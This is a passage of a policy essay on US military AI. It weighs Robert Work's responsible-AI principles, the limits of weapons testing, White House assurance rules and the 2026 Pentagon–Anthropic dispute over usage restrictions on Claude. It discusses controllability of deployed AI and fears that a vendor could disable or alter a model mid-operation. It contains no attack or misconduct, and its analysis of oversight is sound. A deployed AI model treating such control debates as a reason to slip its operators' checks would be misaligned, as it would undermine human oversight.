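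Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 percent, against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Soldiers may therefore trust a machine more because someone tells them it has passed its tests, even if the claim is empty, which makes the quality of the tests behind such claims more important.

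The study offers modest support for Work's hope that the military can train people to use AI well. It does not show that training caused the difference, since the cadets differed from the public in other ways and answered three years later. The cadets also volunteered, and sorting pictures in a survey is much less stressful than combat. Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI*, 2026).

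### The limits of testing

No test program can cover everything that happens in war. Even under ideal conditions, ruling out rare errors takes many trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 1 percent. At that upper limit, a force that used the weapon in 1,000 attacks should expect about ten errors. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the battlefield, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the trials didn't include.

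The NSCAI wanted repeated testing and continuous monitoring because it accepted that test results may not carry over to new settings. Monitoring works well for software that advises a headquarters, but it is less useful for a drone that has lost contact and destroys itself when it hits its target. The drone's operators may learn of a fault only after people have died, if at all. Work's principles make a live link optional, so some of the weapons that most need monitoring might not have one.

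A weapon can also pass every test and still be used in an unlawful attack. Tests can show how often it recognizes a tank, but not whether the likely harm to a family sheltering nearby would be excessive, and they cannot resolve the ICRC's concern about what may change during a long search.

Trust also depends on who does the testing. The NSCAI conceded that self-assessment might not be enough, and found in 2020 that no outside oversight body dealt specifically with AI in national security. Vendors have an interest in choosing tests that their products will pass. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, urges the Pentagon to move beyond "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations" and run its own tests before and after it buys a system. The paper also calls for ways to measure how well people and AI work together, which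 the commission had wanted years before.

The Pentagon's testers can also come under pressure to approve a weapon on schedule. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 partly to guard against this. The office oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports to Congress and the defense secretary. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46. According to his memorandum, an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

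This order did not end testing, because the armed services conduct most of the trials themselves. But it left fewer people outside the services to check their work, just as the Pentagon was buying more systems that need repeated testing. That reduction matters more for Work's position than for a policy of live supervision, because his position has fewer other safeguards if the tests are poor.

### The White House's assurance rules

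The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, makes assurance one of four pillars of national security AI policy. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A "robust" system must maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions, whereas the Pentagon's "reliable" principle requires testing only within a system's defined uses. The memorandum does not specify how well a system must perform or how agencies should measure performance.

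The assurance clause also directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect forces from losing a system during a mission, but it does not affect whether the system recognizes its targets correctly.

The White House gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), 120 days to submit standard TEVV methods for review. A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance was due by the same deadline, 3 October. No public version of either was known by early December. The methods may still exist, because the memorandum calls for publication only "where appropriate" and allows classified versions. The NSA works mainly on intelligence and cybersecurity, so its methods may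 address tampering better than targeting errors. The memorandum also calls for plans for an AI test range, but building one depends on funding from Congress.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the plans for test methods and a test range, since a standard's value depends on the means to verify it. They also listed independent evaluation among the memorandum's elements, but the memorandum's public text does not require testers to be independent of the developer or of the agency that wants the system. The experts urged Congress to write the main provisions into law, which would make it harder for a later president to drop them.

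Critics doubted that the safeguards would have much effect. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. Better TEVV would not address that complaint, because a surveillance system can work as intended and still violate people's rights. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven and the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was more concerned about haste. PureSource News reported that he called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen". The memorandum's public text has no rule for when an agency can't manage both speed and rigorous testing.

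## Whether responsible use gives democracies an advantage, and whether principles are enough

Testing takes time, and a rival may not wait. Part of Work's answer is that the rivalry with China is "as much a values competition as it is a technological competition", as he put it at the Pentagon news conference of April 2021, according to Rev's transcript. He argued that authoritarian governments use technology in ways that reflect how they rule, and that China wanted AI to watch its population and suppress minorities. He also thought that technology platforms carry their makers' values abroad. For example, he said 5G equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, had let a customer country surveil its own people.

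Work has repeated the point elsewhere. WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm, quotes him as saying the NSCAI's report "is not primarily about national defense". On SparkGov, the website of the AI company whose board he has sat on, he said the main reason to win was to maintain and defend democratic values across the world, with economic and military benefits second.

These remarks explain why Work wants the United States to win, but they don't show that using AI responsibly would help it win. Someone who shares his fear of Chinese surveillance could conclude that the Pentagon should drop every safeguard that slows it down. To defend the safeguards on competitive grounds, Work also has to argue that they make a military stronger.

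### How responsible use could help

Responsible use might make allies more willing to fight alongside American AI. Work said in April 2021 that the United States would not succeed alone and that allied AI systems must be able to work with American ones, but he did not say that allies would join because American AI was responsible. His advice on keeping allies was about trade. *Can the US win the AI race with China?* (Malloy, 2021) reports that he wanted to limit export controls and ease "Buy American" rules. The link between responsible AI and allied support is therefore an inference, but it is plausible. An ally that must review new weapons under its own law would need test records before connecting its forces to an American targeting system. However, an ally that depends on American protection may accept a careless partner.

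Responsible use might also make engineers and companies more willing to help the military, though this too is a reconstruction of Work's reasoning. He counted talent as an American strength, but he attributed this to the country's appeal to skilled people and warned that the country could lose it through poor immigration policy. The history of Project Maven, which he founded, supports the idea that responsible use attracts help better than his remarks do. Google let its Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018.

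A third version of the argument is that the public would tolerate military AI for longer, especially after an accident, if it trusted the safeguards. In *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026), Senator Chris Coons claimed that "vast majorities" of Americans support limits on AI surveillance and on fully autonomous military operations. Even if he is right, that shows only that ignoring such limits could be politically damaging.

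The most direct military benefit of responsible use would be commanders' trust in their tools, since they are unlikely to use a system they distrust. At the same news conference as Work, Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, credited a "rock solid ethical baseline" with driving the Pentagon's testing and, in the end, its trust in AI. Work would build trust more through testing and training than through ethics. He wanted troops to learn what machines cannot do and what nobody should ask machines to do. The West Point experiment suggested that such trust is only as well founded as the tests behind it.

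### Work's comparison with China

Work's comparison of the two countries does little to support this argument. The NSCAI divided AI into six parts, which it called the "AI stack". Breaking Defense's *China Leads US In 3 Of 6 AI Areas* (2021) reported his verdict on each, and the transcript contains his reasons.

| Part of the stack | Ahead in 2021, according to Work | His explanation |
|---|---|---|
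| Talent | United States | It attracts the best people from around the world |
| Hardware | United States | The wider West shares this lead |
| Algorithms | United States | China could catch up within five to ten years |
| Data | China | It has a great deal of data and fewer privacy restrictions |
| Applications | China | It is very good at them |
| Integration | China | It has a coherent national strategy |

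Robert Work judged the United States ahead overall because he considered talent, hardware and algorithms the most important parts of the comparison. This was a judgment rather than a measurement, and it is now more than five years old.

Privacy is the only democratic value in Work's explanations, and he presents it as a disadvantage. He did not attribute any American lead to ethics. NSCAI took a similar view in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, where it asked how to compete with a rival "without compromising U.S. values". That wording treats those values as something to protect rather than as a source of strength.

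Responsible use may hold democracies back less than it appears to. Data on shoppers and faces is of little use for recognizing a submarine, and the Pentagon has two decades of its own combat data. China leads in integration because it has a strategy, and the United States could adopt one without weakening any safeguard. On this evidence, the benefits of responsible use may offset some of its disadvantages, but Work has not shown a net advantage.

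### The strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon's current leadership sees the same race but reaches a different conclusion. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly more dangerous for the force than "imperfect alignment", in which an AI system's behavior doesn't fully match what people intend.

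The argument for giving operators a system early is that a test range can't reproduce everything that happens in the field. Operators find faults within days, developers correct them, and the force learns faster than an enemy that is still testing. This works well for office software, where a mistake may waste an hour of someone's time, but much less well for weapons, where a fault may kill the people who discover it.

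One of the strategy's seven lead projects, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each one. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and he created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

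Much of this resembles what Work asked for. In 2021 he wanted leaders to set a direction and penalize anyone who didn't follow it, to buy commercial AI wherever possible, and to put an AI development team in every combatant command. He recommended spending about $8 billion a year on AI research and development. But he treated ethics as part of all these efforts, and wanted senior leaders' training to emphasize it.

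Hegseth's passage on ethics is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It requires AI models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

The strategy neither mentions nor rescinds the five ethical principles, but it orders the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its directives. As of December 2026, the principles therefore remain formally in force, and the published text of Directive 3000.09 still requires reviewers to check AI in weapons against them. It is not publicly known whether officials apply them as they did before January.

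### The dispute with Anthropic

The demand for "any lawful use" led to a break with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

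Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that lawmakers wrote existing laws without AI in mind. He accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

Hegseth objected that no vendor should hold a veto over the military. Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He said the company had suggested that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case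 more generally, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it.

The Pentagon denied wanting either of the prohibited uses. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying it did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, the argument was mostly about who decides which uses are allowed. But Parnell's phrase rules out less than it seems to, because an autonomous weapon that a soldier switches on does involve a human. Both Directive 3000.09 and Work's principles allow such a weapon.

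On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk or to compel its services under the Defense Production Act. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court.

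On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The judge noted that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. She also thought the government had not acted as if it really feared sabotage, since Michael had written to Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

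On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation against Anthropic by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block uses the Pentagon considered necessary. The statute was broader than the one in the California case, and the majority held that it did not require a bad motive. Anthropic lacks access to deployed models, but the judges answered that it shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth's 30-day target for new models makes the Pentagon more dependent on these new versions. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any replacement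 supplier would also have to choose between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and risking the label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. No decision was known by early December, so the Pentagon may still exclude Claude. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October.

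Work had made no known statement on the January strategy or this dispute by early December. His principles would not clearly support either side. He accepts autonomous weapons but would want tests to determine whether Claude is reliable enough to control one.

The dispute bears on the idea that responsible use attracts engineers and companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and MeriTalk reported that workers from several technology firms signed an open letter. CCIA, a trade group that also backed Anthropic in court, thinks the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors, according to its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Yet protest by engineers has not so far left the Pentagon without suppliers, and OpenAI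 announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time of the break.

Ironically for Work's claim about platforms, the American government rejected Anthropic's two restrictions, which are a clear case of an American product carrying its maker's values. The Pentagon could reply that in a democracy, elected officials, not companies, should choose those values.

### Are the principles enough?

Critics of voluntary principles can point to how little the five statements constrained any of this. One reason is that Work himself found their wording too general to guide combat. General terms can also be redefined. Hegseth's strategy keeps the term "Responsible AI" but uses it for models free of ideological tuning and vendors' restrictions.

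No one outside the Pentagon enforces the principles, and the officials who review autonomous weapons all work there. Anthropic's lawsuits concern whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, not whether its use of AI meets its own standards. In March 2026, more than two dozen former officials, academics and technology experts asked Congress for clear rules on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon's Attack on Anthropic* lists Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, and Steve Feldstein, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, among the signers.

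New leaders can also drop the principles, as Human Rights Watch has argued about Pentagon policy in general. The Barrier Removal Board makes this easier. Because neither the principles nor Directive 3000.09 is a statute, the board might be able to waive parts of both under the wording of the January strategy, though there is no public sign that it has.

Defenders of the current system reply that the principles were never the main safeguard. The law of war binds American forces regardless of what a strategy memo omits, and "any lawful use" does not permit unlawful attacks. Directive 3000.09 also binds Pentagon staff and is backed by a senior review. The principles have also had practical effects. Groen credited them with shaping testing, and they are now part of the senior review.

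This reply is strongest for attacks on the battlefield. The law of war doesn't set an acceptable error rate for software, and it does little to limit surveillance at home. *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), from the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT, argues that existing law leaves people unprotected against AI surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law is not enough. The directive is more specific about weapons, but Hegseth can rewrite it. Because the Pentagon does not publish its weapon reviews, outsiders cannot tell whether the principles ever changed or stopped a weapon.

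### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

The next version of Directive 3000.09 will be an early test. If it keeps the standard of human judgment and the check against the principles, defenders of internal policy will have more reason for confidence. If both disappear without a vote in Congress, critics will have been right that such rules last only while leaders who want them are in office.

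Speed and caution are harder to compare. The most useful evidence would be the error rates of systems that the Pentagon fielded after waiving tests, compared with those of similar systems that went through the full process. Hegseth's case would be much stronger if the rates were about equal and the systems fielded sooner also improved sooner. Work's would be stronger if units used well-tested systems more often and had to withdraw fewer of them.

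The claimed advantage over China depends on how allies and suppliers behave when responsible use requires them to give something up. The argument would be stronger if an ally refused to connect its forces to an American system because of poor test records, or if leading engineers left firms that accept "any lawful use". If allies keep buying American systems and the best AI companies keep signing contracts regardless, responsible use may still be right, but it will be hard to call it a competitive advantage. Much of the evidence on errors and waivers will be classified, so congressional committees may be able to judge it long before the public can.
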